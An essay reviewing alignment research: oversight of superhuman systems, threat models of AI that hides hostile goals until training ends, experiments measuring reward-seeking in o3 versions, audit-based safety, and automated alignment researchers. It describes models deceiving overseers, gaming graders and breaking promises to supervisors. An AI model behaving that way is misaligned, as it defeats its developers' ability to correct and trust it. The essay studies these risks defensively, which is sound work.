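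One difficulty is overseeing a system smarter than its overseers. When people can tell from a transcript whether a model did something wrong, they can change the training and check whether the change helped. But suppose a model rewrites a bank's software and leaves a flaw too subtle for any engineer to see. The reviewers approve the work, so training rewards it, and the next version of the model is a little more likely to do the same. Adding reviewers wouldn't help if none of them could see the flaw.

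Hubinger wrote that transcripts had grown long enough for people to want AI help in reading them, but that nothing in them was beyond human understanding yet. That is less clearly true a year later, now that AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

Leike accepts this point almost entirely. He says alignment is still "on easy mode", and that improving a superhuman model would be like trying to raise its score on a test that nobody can see or fully trust. He also reports that Anthropic spent much of 2025 on ways to supervise hard tasks with no clear right answer, made little progress, and doesn't really know why.

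The other hard part is making sure a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it keeps doing so where nobody can check. In early 2024, Hubinger described three ways this could go wrong and estimated the probability that each would become catastrophic.

He used to think there was a 5–10% chance that pretraining alone, which teaches a model to predict text, would produce a model with harmful goals. Models have since grown much larger and still seem to be predictors after pretraining, so he has lowered his estimate to 1–5%.

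Hubinger gave 10–15% to the possibility that RL would bring out a bad persona from the many a model can imitate. This has happened, but the bad personas have been easy to spot because they write their plans down in their reasoning and mistake fake scenarios for real ones. He expects that to change as models improve. A weak model can imitate a villainous computer from a film, but it can't convincingly imitate a real superintelligence, so adopting that persona wouldn't raise its scores in training. A much stronger model could imitate one well enough to score highly, and training might then reinforce the persona. If the model's idea of a superintelligence is hostile, the persona would also be good at hiding its hostility.

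He gave the highest figure, 20–25%, to training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Labs have strong commercial reasons to do this. Money, influence and staying in operation help with almost any long task, so training would reward a model for seeking them. With enough such training, the model might become an agent with consistent goals of its own. It would then have a reason to behave well until training was over, because bad behaviour would lead the lab to change those goals. Its scores would look like those of an aligned model, so training would not correct it.

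Hubinger gives the example of Andon Labs' simulated vending-machine business, which is only a test. He worries about how a model would turn out if a lab trained it on tasks like that until it was very good at them.

These percentages are one person's guesses, and the only one seriously tested against evidence has fallen, which is a reason to doubt the other two a little more. But the lack of disasters so far is little evidence about the vending-machine kind of training, because labs had hardly begun it in late 2025. Garriga-Alonso's argument about learning from mistakes is also limited, because it works only for failures that people notice, and on Hubinger's account the dangerous personas and agents are the ones that would stop failing visibly.

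### Models that try to please the grader

There is now some evidence about whether more reinforcement learning makes models behave well for the wrong reasons. The suspicion is that a model may learn to work out what earns a high score from its automated grader instead of what its developers or users want.

Seeking reward is different from cheating, as Meinke (2026) explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A model that sees how to fake its way past a coding test, but does honest work because it decides a grader would probably catch it, is seeking reward without cheating. In an old experiment, an AI steering a boat in a video game went round in circles because that scored points. It exploited its reward without any concept of a grader.

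The honest-looking reward-seeker is hard to detect because it acts just like an aligned model whenever the grader and the developer want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate the two by changing what a model believes. They took two copies of it. For one copy, they generated thousands of fake memos, articles and papers in which the grader prefers coding style A and OpenAI's leadership prefers style B. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. After training each copy on its documents, they gave both ordinary coding tasks and counted how often each used style A. If R is that rate, the measure is

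R(grader prefers A, leadership prefers B) − R(grader prefers B, leadership prefers A)

If style A appears in 70% of the first copy's programs and 30% of the second's, the result is +40 points, which means that the model follows the grader. A negative result would mean that it follows the leadership.

The team used documents instead of simply stating the preferences in a prompt, because a clever model might suspect that the prompt was a test and choose the answer that testers would like. The documents described more than one authority because a model that read about only one might assume that the others agreed. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The team then tried the full method on models it had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership.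 On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which of the three each model had been trained to please.

Højmark and colleagues then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the balance between those two sides changed comparatively little.

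Another test measured honesty by giving the model a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks, and 9% if they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version's normal rate was close to 87%, which means that the documents about rewarding task completion hadn't taught it to lie, and that it became honest when the other documents led it to believe honesty would score well.

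A reward-seeking model could pass an alignment audit by predicting what the auditor wants to see. Training it to behave better might only teach it what scores well in the training exercises. Adding more varied exercises, the usual remedy, may not help either, because a model that correctly predicts what is rewarded will also get top scores on the new ones.

But the o3 versions were unfinished and had no safety training, so customers never used them, and nearly all the tasks involved code. The effect may also depend on how a lab does its RL. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and didn't find the effect.

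However, newer models from the leading labs show signs of it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's activations found traces of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where the prompt hadn't mentioned grading and the model had written nothing about it. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current models as increasingly resembling an effort to do well in training and tests.

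This is a problem for anyone who relies on developers to adopt what is useful to them. A lab loses customers when its model cheats, so it will pay for better graders that catch the cheating. A reward-seeking model would then cheat less, which would improve the product and satisfy the lab, but the model would still care only about its score.

### Why varied training could make this worse

In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in RL make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking.

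Suppose a lab has enough computing power for 10,000 practice runs. If it divides them evenly among 10 kinds of exercise, a habit rewarded in only one kind has 1,000 chances to grow stronger, compared with 10 chances if there are 1,000 kinds. A habit of working out what the grader will reward can be reinforced in all 10,000 runs either way. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough.

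Kutasov and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since more varied safety exercises improved their models. Both findings can be right, because trying to do what people actually want, like seeking reward, is a strategy that works everywhere, so long as graders reward it. Variety weakens narrow habits, and whether an honest disposition or a reward-seeking one replaces them presumably depends on which is stronger beforehand and how often graders make mistakes. If so, the constitution documents may be most valuable before heavy RL begins. Nobody has yet shown that they would change the outcome in a run as large as o3's.

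A theory of this kind is one of the few ways researchers can learn something today about models that don't exist yet. Apollo Research has shifted its priorities in this direction. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that tests of current models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

### Whether today's methods have to last

Halberstadt doesn't think prosaic alignment will work on a superintelligence that has repeatedly improved itself, but he supports it anyway. Researchers have spent years on theoretical alignment without coming close to a solution. He observes that the Riemann hypothesis was also very hard, and that AI aligned only by prosaic methods proved it without doing too much harm. If there is no pause and humanity survives, he is almost certain it will be because someone told a descendant of today's models to solve alignment and it did a decent job. Today's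 methods therefore have to keep working until a model is good enough to do that, perhaps a couple of generations from now.

Leike has much the same goal. He wants a model that is as good at alignment research as his team, and that the team members can trust more than they trust themselves. People could still follow such a model's work because it would be in their own field. If they could eventually have worked out how to align a superintelligence, the model could too.

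This requires much less of prosaic methods. A method that works for two more generations of models and then fails can't be used to align a superintelligence directly, but it may be all that Halberstadt needs. Labs also have a reason to adopt such methods, since they want AIs that do research without sabotaging it.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes how a lab might keep its models trustworthy for that long without understanding alignment deeply. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. A lab trains a model and audits it in half a dozen or more largely independent ways, such as reading its activations and trying to provoke it into misbehaving. If an audit finds a warning sign, the lab looks for the cause, returns to an earlier point in training and tries again. It keeps monitoring the model after release.

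The weakness of this approach is that a lab may keep training models until one passes its audits, and end up with a model that is good at passing but not aligned. Suppose the audits pass every aligned model and catch 90% of misaligned ones, and the lab learns nothing between attempts. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, the one that finally passes has a 9% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in ten does, the chance is 47%. The risk that remains after the same audits therefore depends on how good the training already is, which is a reason to improve both. Anthropic expects the approach to start failing once models are substantially better than people at reasoning.

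Hubinger also wants AI to do most of the work on the hard parts, but he gives several reasons for people not to wait until it can. The AI doing the research has to be aligned itself, which may require solving some of the hard parts first. People who have never worked on a problem can't tell an AI what they need or judge how well it is doing. And the labs may be racing, with no time to do everything at the end.

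### Whether anyone could check the answer

Halberstadt says people should trust the AI's solution "but verify" it. The obvious objection is that they couldn't verify it. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, or have a computer check it if the proof is in a formal language. A model that has to solve alignment would instead give people an argument that a certain way of training will produce a safe superintelligence. Some of that argument might be mathematics, but the rest would be claims about a system that nobody has built and that people couldn't safely build to test the claims.

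Halberstadt would probably reply that more of the problem should be put in mathematical terms. He thinks theoretical researchers should now look for ways to break alignment into concrete mathematical questions that later models can answer. This would help, but someone would still have to judge whether the answers together mean that a real system is safe.

Researchers could test some of the other claims by building models with known faults, such as a hidden goal, and checking whether the proposed training removes them. Hubinger expects careful trials of this sort to provide the best evidence for a training method. A method that fails to remove a planted fault from a weak model probably can't be trusted on a strong one. Success is less informative, because a planted fault may be easier to remove than one that arises by itself.

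A reader of Leike's essay argued that science corrects itself partly because different people make different mistakes. If five independent reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing an error, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 times. Five copies of one model may all miss it 20% of the time, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The reader added that research involves judgement throughout, including in what to plot and which odd result to follow up, so people can't check only the risky decisions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) limited its AI researchers to faults that benchmarks can measure, partly because flawed human judgement could let errors through on harder problems.

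Reward-seeking makes this worse. The people who review an AI's alignment research are in effect its graders. If the AI is like the late version of o3, it will produce the argument it expects them to accept. That may well be the correct argument if the reviewers can spot mistakes, but if they can't, they could accept an incorrect one just as readily.

People could check many parts of a solution, at least while models are near human level and write out their work in steps that people can follow, so "nobody could check" is too strong. They could also use models from several companies to make shared errors less likely. But they would have to rely on the model's honesty for the rest, which would grow as the model got smarter. Halberstadt's plan therefore needs methods that show why a model behaves well, because a method that only improves behaviour wouldn't let people tell whether the model doing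 the research is honest or merely persuasive. Højmark and colleagues' measurement is an early attempt at such a method, and OpenAI has already helped to run it on its own model.

### The claim that alignment is neither solvable nor sufficient

The difficulty of checking can be stated mathematically. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, November 2026) puts this mathematical version at the centre of a broader argument against the idea that alignment could be solved once and for all. The paper makes three claims.

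One difficulty is that alignment has no clear target. People's values conflict and change, and AI may itself change them. Judging an AI by the results of its actions doesn't help, because the judgment can change as more results appear. If an AI had invented the transformer in 2000, everyone would have considered it aligned, but if transformers later led to a disaster, the same act would count as misaligned.

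The second claim is that even with a clear target, nobody can guarantee that a system will meet it in every situation. Computer scientists have proved that no procedure can determine, for every sufficiently general program, whether it will always meet a given target. Such a procedure exists for simpler neural networks, but it may take impossibly long to run. Similar results apply to monitors meant to determine whether an action will cause harm.

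The third is that aligned systems can still do harm together. Großmann cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which teams of AI agents, built from models trained to follow Claude's constitution, met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethics.

The second claim doesn't support the word "solvable" in the title. The proofs concern procedures that must work for every possible system. Programmers routinely prove that particular programs will stop, even though no procedure can determine this for every program. A developer can likewise choose to build a system that is easier to check. Großmann grants that these are worst-case results and that people can solve narrow problems under restricted conditions. The proofs still rule out a general guarantee, but Leike and Halberstadt want only enough evidence to trust a particular model with a particular job.

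Großmann replies that "good enough" may not suffice at scale, because rare failures add up. Evans gave a similar warning about ChatGPT. This is a good argument for making failures even rarer, but not for giving up on alignment.

The first claim is true of human values as a whole, but it matters less for the failures that most alignment researchers worry about. People who disagree about nearly everything can agree that an AI shouldn't deceive its operators or break into other companies' computers. Großmann answers that in a complex society nobody can identify every catastrophic risk in advance. That is true, but developers can still work on the risks they have identified.

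The third claim is mostly correct. An aligned model can give a criminal harmless-looking help or swamp a public office with applications, and no amount of training on single models will fix every problem of this sort. The evidence about teams of agents is weaker than it sounds because, as Großmann concedes, none of the studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The claim is a good argument for spending on institutions as well as on alignment, as the paper recommends, but it doesn't make alignment research less useful. Outsiders can also contribute, since a developer that tests its agents one at a time would miss faults that appear only in groups, and anyone who can pay for several copies of a model can look for them.

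## Whether the value of research depends on when powerful AI arrives

A method that would keep working on stronger models can still come too late if powerful AI arrives before a lab has adopted it. Some researchers therefore choose projects based on when they expect powerful AI to arrive, while others argue that the timing hardly matters to the choice.

People on both sides tend to confuse three claims about a project: that it is useful even if powerful AI arrives soon, that it is useful even if powerful AI takes decades, and that it is equally useful either way. A project can be useful in both cases but ten times as useful in one as in the other, so showing that it is useful in both doesn't show that timelines don't matter.

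### Probability times leverage

Leverage is how much a given effort improves the outcome if powerful AI arrives at a particular date. If p(t) is the probability that it arrives at date t, and L(t) is a project's leverage in that case, the project's expected value is the sum over all dates

V = Σ p(t) × L(t)

If L is the same for every date, V equals L because the probabilities add up to 1, so judging the project would not require a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive.

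As an example with invented numbers, suppose that powerful AI will arrive in either 2028 or 2038, and that leverage is the number of percentage points by which research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. A quick method, such as a monitor that a lab could switch on within months, lowers the chance by 0.10 points if AI arrives in 2028, but by only 0.02 points if it arrives in 2038, because by then labs would probably have built something similar anyway. A theoretical programme that needs ten years of work has no effect if AI arrives in 2028, but lowers the chance by 0.20 points if it arrives in 2038.

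| Project | Leverage if AI arrives in 2028 | Leverage if AI arrives in 2038 | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick method | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Theoretical programme | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The quick method is valuable whether powerful AI arrives on the early date, 2028, or the later one, but it is five times as valuable on the early date. The theory is valuable only on the later date. The choice between them therefore depends on how likely each date is. At even odds the theory is better, but the quick method becomes better once the chance of 2028 rises above about 64%.

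The sum holds the probability of each arrival date fixed, but a method that labs adopt because it improves their products may change those probabilities. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if powerful AI arrives in 2028 and 10% if it arrives in 2038. If the quick method attracts enough investment to move one percentage point of probability from 2038 to 2028, it adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, which is more than the 0.06 it removes.

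### Unfinished research as instructions for AI

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) gives a reason to doubt the zero in the table. At some point AI will be able to do alignment research, with people or alone, and someone will have to decide what it works on. People can direct it well only to lines of research they already understand fairly well. They can include even a hopelessly incomplete theory in their instructions. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

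So it may make sense to start on a theory that would take people decades to make practical, even if AI will be able to continue the work within a few years or months. Nesov mainly has in mind agent foundations, the attempt to define precisely what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. This argument matters less for work on today's language models, which may prove useful before AI takes up the research.

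In the comments, Charbel-Raphaël agreed that half a paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but thought that short timelines still cut the usefulness of such work by "probably a factor of 10". Work on theory also takes time away from current models and policy. The theory may be misguided, and giving it to AI researchers could then entrench the mistake. And people who have invested years in theory have an obvious motive to find reasons it still matters.

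Nobody has data behind the factor of ten, but it can be applied to the example. The theory's leverage in 2028 becomes 0.02 instead of zero, and its expected value at even odds rises from 0.10 to 0.11. The quick method now has the higher expected value when the chance that powerful AI arrives in 2028 is above about 69%, up from 64%. Someone who is sure of 2028 should still choose the quick method, which is worth five times as much as the theory on that date. Nesov's argument therefore supports well the claim that theory is valuable even if time is short, but not the claim in the title.

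The argument also assumes that somebody will put AI to work on the theory. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that a lab's AI workers will pursue a direction only if the lab's leaders choose it or defer to an AI that does. A direction that the leaders don't respect will probably get no AI labor, so theorists should work on their credibility and on a theory of change that others accept. On this view, adoption matters even for research that no lab could use today.

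John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disagreed with Jurkovic. He argued that no lab keeps its lead for long, and that as long as one of the leading labs sells access to its models, outsiders can use AI nearly as good as the best for whatever they like. He thought they should learn how best to use AI systems that do research instead of trying to win over lab leaders. Lucas Teixeira answered that labs have far more computing power and would spend most of it on their own research once AI could do that research. Outsiders might then make faster progress than ever and still finish their work after someone had built a dangerous system.

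Thane Ruthenis added that labs may stop selling their best models once these become too useful for cyberattacks. And when progress speeds up, a model three months behind the best could be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4. In August 2026, OpenAI had an unreleased model for which it couldn't rule out the highest level of cyber risk in its own rules, which is close to the situation Ruthenis described. Outsiders can still do a lot with public models, but they can't count on having the best ones when it matters most. If AI researchers work on only one in four unfinished theories, the average leverage of an unfinished theory in 2028 falls from 0.02 to 0.005.

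Other readers doubted that anyone could trust the AI. One called the argument "just cope", arguing that the AI that is supposed to continue the research is itself misaligned and that short timelines very likely mean everyone dies. Another reader, more constructively, proposed that people with little time left should prepare a way to verify an approach and find out whether it could work at all. This advice seems right for theorists, because a clear statement of what would count as a solution helps people both direct the AI's work and check it.

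### The 18 months before an idea is in use

Wentworth had made a broader claim in August 2022, under the username johnswentworth, in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*. Wentworth argued that implementing the best available alignment idea, testing it a little and deploying it would take about 18 months. The work would probably take under six months, but the longer estimate allows for people underestimating how long projects take. If powerful AI is more than 18 months away, Wentworth argued, researchers should look for better ideas and a deeper understanding, whether they have 10 years or 100. For decisions about recruiting and training people, Wentworth put the relevant period at about five years.

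A commenter called sudo objected that some ideas are worth developing only if there is time to finish them. Wentworth replied that important foundational progress comes mostly from solving problems that many approaches share, so each solution makes several strategies possible and probably brings some benefit early. If so, the example should not have given the theoretical programme a value of zero in any scenario. But this depends on choosing the right problems, and theorists disagree about which those are.

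Daniel Paleka argued that powerful AI will probably resemble current models if it arrives within ten years, but that if it takes 30, someone may have invented a new design on which today's interpretability methods fail completely. Wentworth agreed that the design matters a lot, but said researchers should ask about it directly instead of asking for a date. Adam Jermyn replied that the date is also evidence about the design. If humanity lost the ability to make chips, for example, powerful AI would take longer, and researchers would have time to invent designs that need less computing power. Timelines therefore affect the choice between studying current models and working on theory that would apply to any design.

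The 18 months cover engineering by a competent team that already wants to use the idea. Outsiders also need time to persuade a lab. This can be quick. Anthropic used a version of activation oracles within about two months, though some of its own staff had worked on them. An outsider with no such contacts might need years, so timelines would matter to them over a correspondingly longer period.

Even if the 18-month rule is right, it has different consequences now. In 2022 Wentworth could say that most forecasters were very confident that AI wouldn't take off within 18 months, but four years later far fewer are. Anyone who accepts the rule and gives a substantial probability to powerful AI by mid-2028 has to conclude that some researchers should be preparing today's best methods for use.

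### How much weight the early dates deserve

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks nobody has enough evidence to settle on an early or a late date. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) recommends planning for a wide range of dates. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress, with an 80% range of three to a hundred years away. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord kept the 2038 median but could not rule out such AI arriving in nine months.

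Such a wide range of possible arrival dates reduces the value of slow projects less than people tend to assume. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that transformative AI arrives first, because a person's best option is often several times as good as the next.

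Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with much of this but replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. On those odds a five-year project that is useless if late keeps only half its value. It has to be twice as good as something that pays off at once, compared with 1.25 times on Ord's odds. (The two aren't forecasting quite the same event, so the comparison is rough.)

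Greenblatt also thinks work has more leverage if powerful AI arrives soon, because fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, the risk is greater, and it's easier to plan for a world that still looks like the present one. Work aimed at an early arrival also tends to help if AI arrives late, whereas work aimed at a late arrival helps less if AI arrives early. The table shows this pattern, though Nesov's argument makes the difference smaller. A commenter doubted that planning for short timelines does so little harm, because companies such as Anthropic have used the possibility of an early arrival to justify building frontier models.

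Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes part of the reasoning about leverage. The research group compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and points out that preventing a takeover by AI is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. For work that aims to prevent one,

leverage = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

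The value of the future depends on when powerful AI arrives because other things can also go wrong. If AI automates AI research by 2027, a sudden jump in ability could let a handful of people seize power. By 2045, authoritarian governments, especially China's, are likely to have more control over the outcome. Two Forethought researchers estimated the value separately, and both put it highest for 2035, at 1.29 and 1.54 times the value for 2027. By these estimates, reducing the risk by one percentage point in 2035 is worth as much as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. If a factor of 1.4 applied to 2038 in the earlier example, with no help from AI researchers, the quick method would be worth more than the theory only if the chance of powerful AI arriving in 2028 were above 72%.

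Forethought warns that the same researchers might have ranked the dates differently on another day, so nobody should choose a career based on these factors. Its advice about who should plan for which date is more robust. Experienced researchers who can start immediately probably have the most leverage if powerful AI arrives soon, when skilled people will be scarcer than money. Funders probably have more leverage if it arrives around 2035, because money can grow in the meantime, whereas a researcher can't save this year's work for later. Funders may also later be able to buy the labour of thousands of automated researchers, without having to find and train people.

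Outside researchers who depend on developers to adopt their work have another reason to focus on scenarios where powerful AI arrives early. Many people in AI safety now work at the leading labs or collaborate with them, so a new method has a decent chance of reaching someone who can use it. Those contacts may not help if a different organisation leads in 2045. Forethought expects the safety community's influence to shrink as the field gets more crowded, governments take control of projects, or the lead passes to China.

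### Whether to leave the engineering for later

Researchers who expect AI to speed up their work may want to put some of it off. Jurkovic advises delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering takes little effort compared with other kinds of work. That effort is falling quickly. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concluded that everything was in place to automate the engineering involved in building today's AI systems.

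Waiting for better AI tools can save more working time than it adds in delay. For example, a project might take one engineer three years at today's speed, while AI tools double the engineer's speed every year. An engineer who starts now does one year's worth of the work in the first year and two years' worth in the second, finishing after two years. One who waits a year does two years' worth in the second year and the rest in the first three months of the third. The result arrives three months later, but the project takes nine months less of the engineer's time.

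The argument for delay is that it frees people for other work. This is a good argument for a researcher with more ideas than time, but a weaker one if others are waiting for the result. A lab can't start trying a method that doesn't exist yet, and lawmakers may need evidence of a danger this year. Jurkovic also notes that engineering-heavy projects may be especially good for winning a lab's respect. Some work can't go faster however good the tools are. A comment on Nesov's post gives the example of research on ageing, which needs measurements of the same people over many years, so someone has to start measuring before AI can take over the analysis.

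In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Africa (2026) sorted alignment research by how soon AI would be able to do it. Africa expected AI to do nearly all the work of running a clearly specified experiment within 6 to 12 months of March 2026. More open-ended technical work, such as designing a new test for flattery, would follow. Turning a vague worry into a precise question would take longer to automate, because AI can suggest twenty ways to define deception but people still have to judge which one captures the worry. Decisions about what the field should study would come last. Africa concluded that funders should stop paying for people who mainly implement other people's ideas and invest in those with good judgement.

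Africa also guessed that AI would automate well-specified mathematical work 6 to 12 months after it automated experiments. That now looks too cautious. By Africa's own figures, the best model's score on a set of research-level mathematics problems had risen from about 10% to 37.5% in a few months, and AI has since solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. This makes it more likely that AI can finish the mathematics for a theorist who follows Nesov's advice, if someone has stated the problem precisely.

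### Anthropic's automated researchers

The best evidence of how far this has gone is an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten faults in small open models. For each fault, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a method, wrote a short paper on it, and submitted its code to a monitor that checked for forbidden shortcuts. The agent could then train the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see one another's scores and code before trying again.

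The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model was honest 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five tests, and the team combined their scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would score 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%.

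| Fault | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% |
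| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Does harm for an advantage it doesn't need | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's other abilities, but their check could miss drops of around 10 points. All ten winning methods lowered scores on an instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Some of these drops may be noise, but a lab would want to know whether they were real before adopting any of the methods.

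For comparison, the team asked 28 people for ideas. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper about at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the human ideas. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports a 20% margin on deception. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on other abilities and scored above zero.

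The comparison favored the AI, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had one attempt and never saw a result, while the AI figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts, which inflates it even if many of them were equally good. Researchers at a frontier lab, with more time and better incentives, might also have done better. But the agents are useful largely because they can make 150 attempts. Each costs about $4 an hour to run, so five of them working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the cost of the chips, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

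The team also started thirty runs from a human idea, and these did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Human research may still have helped the agents in both groups, because they had all read the published literature. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing the literature survey lowered the share of the gap closed from 29% to 21%, and 98% of the methods for sycophancy followed the same published approach. So AI agents do continue lines of work that people have begun, as Nesov expected, at least if the work is clear enough and there is a score to improve.

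In another trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit for the ten faults, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. The winning data contained only about 2,400 examples. The audit covered only those ten faults, so this method couldn't replace Anthropic's full training. The team also didn't test whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, when a model might learn to seek reward.

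An earlier experiment, which tested how well a strong model can learn from a weaker teacher, is a reason to be careful about such scores. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people recovered 23% of the performance that the strong model could have reached in seven days of work. Claude agents recovered 97% after five more days, for about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the effect disappeared when Anthropic tried the winning method on its production models. Methods from automated researchers may therefore fail at the same stage as methods from human outsiders, when a lab tries them on its own models.

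### Which human work is left

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes kinds of work that AI will probably take over at different times:

- Empirical research designs and runs experiments, once someone has decided what to aim for.
- Conceptual research works out what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it.
- Direct work makes a particular system more aligned, for example by checking its training data or supervising it during training.

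The agents that searched for methods on small models were doing empirical research, and did it well enough to replace much of the human work of trying out variations. Sonnet 5's work on the early Opus 4.8 was closer to direct work. Cotton-Barratt thinks automating empirical research is not very urgent, because it takes nearly the same abilities as research on making AI more capable, which labs are automating anyway.

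The experiment still relied on conceptual research, which on this definition includes designing tests. People chose the ten faults and the tests, and before accepting a test they read about 25 of its examples and 25 answers from models. Their choices mattered because when the agents trained against only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. If nobody had described a fault, there would be no test for it, so the agents would have nothing to improve.

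Progress is much harder to measure in conceptual research. Carlsmith compares empirical alignment research to normal science, which people have a good record of judging. In conceptual research, people mostly have to decide whether an argument convinces them, and alignment researchers often disagree. Carlsmith is still hopeful, because automated experiments could test ways of checking arguments, such as having AIs criticise one another's work. The lab would also have to give that work enough computing power, staff and time, and it might not.

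Cotton-Barratt expects a period in which AI does a great deal of empirical research but not yet good conceptual research. That makes it more valuable for people to work out what the experiments should measure, because agents that optimize hard for a flawed measure of alignment could produce worse systems than people who followed their best guess about training. On this view, automated experiments and direct work mainly serve to keep AI safe enough until conceptual research can be automated too. Leike's hope of handing alignment research to a trusted model depends on getting through that period.

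Automation also lowers the value of some quick methods, which otherwise seem the best choice if time is short. If there is an 80% chance that a lab's own agents would develop the monitor in the example soon enough, an outsider who builds it lowers the risk in 2028 by only 0.02 points instead of 0.10. That is no more than the unfinished theory is worth on that date after Charbel-Raphaël's discount. Automation reduces the value of discovering a new fault, as Evans's group did with insecure code, by much less, because agents can't start working on a fault until someone has found it and written a test for it.
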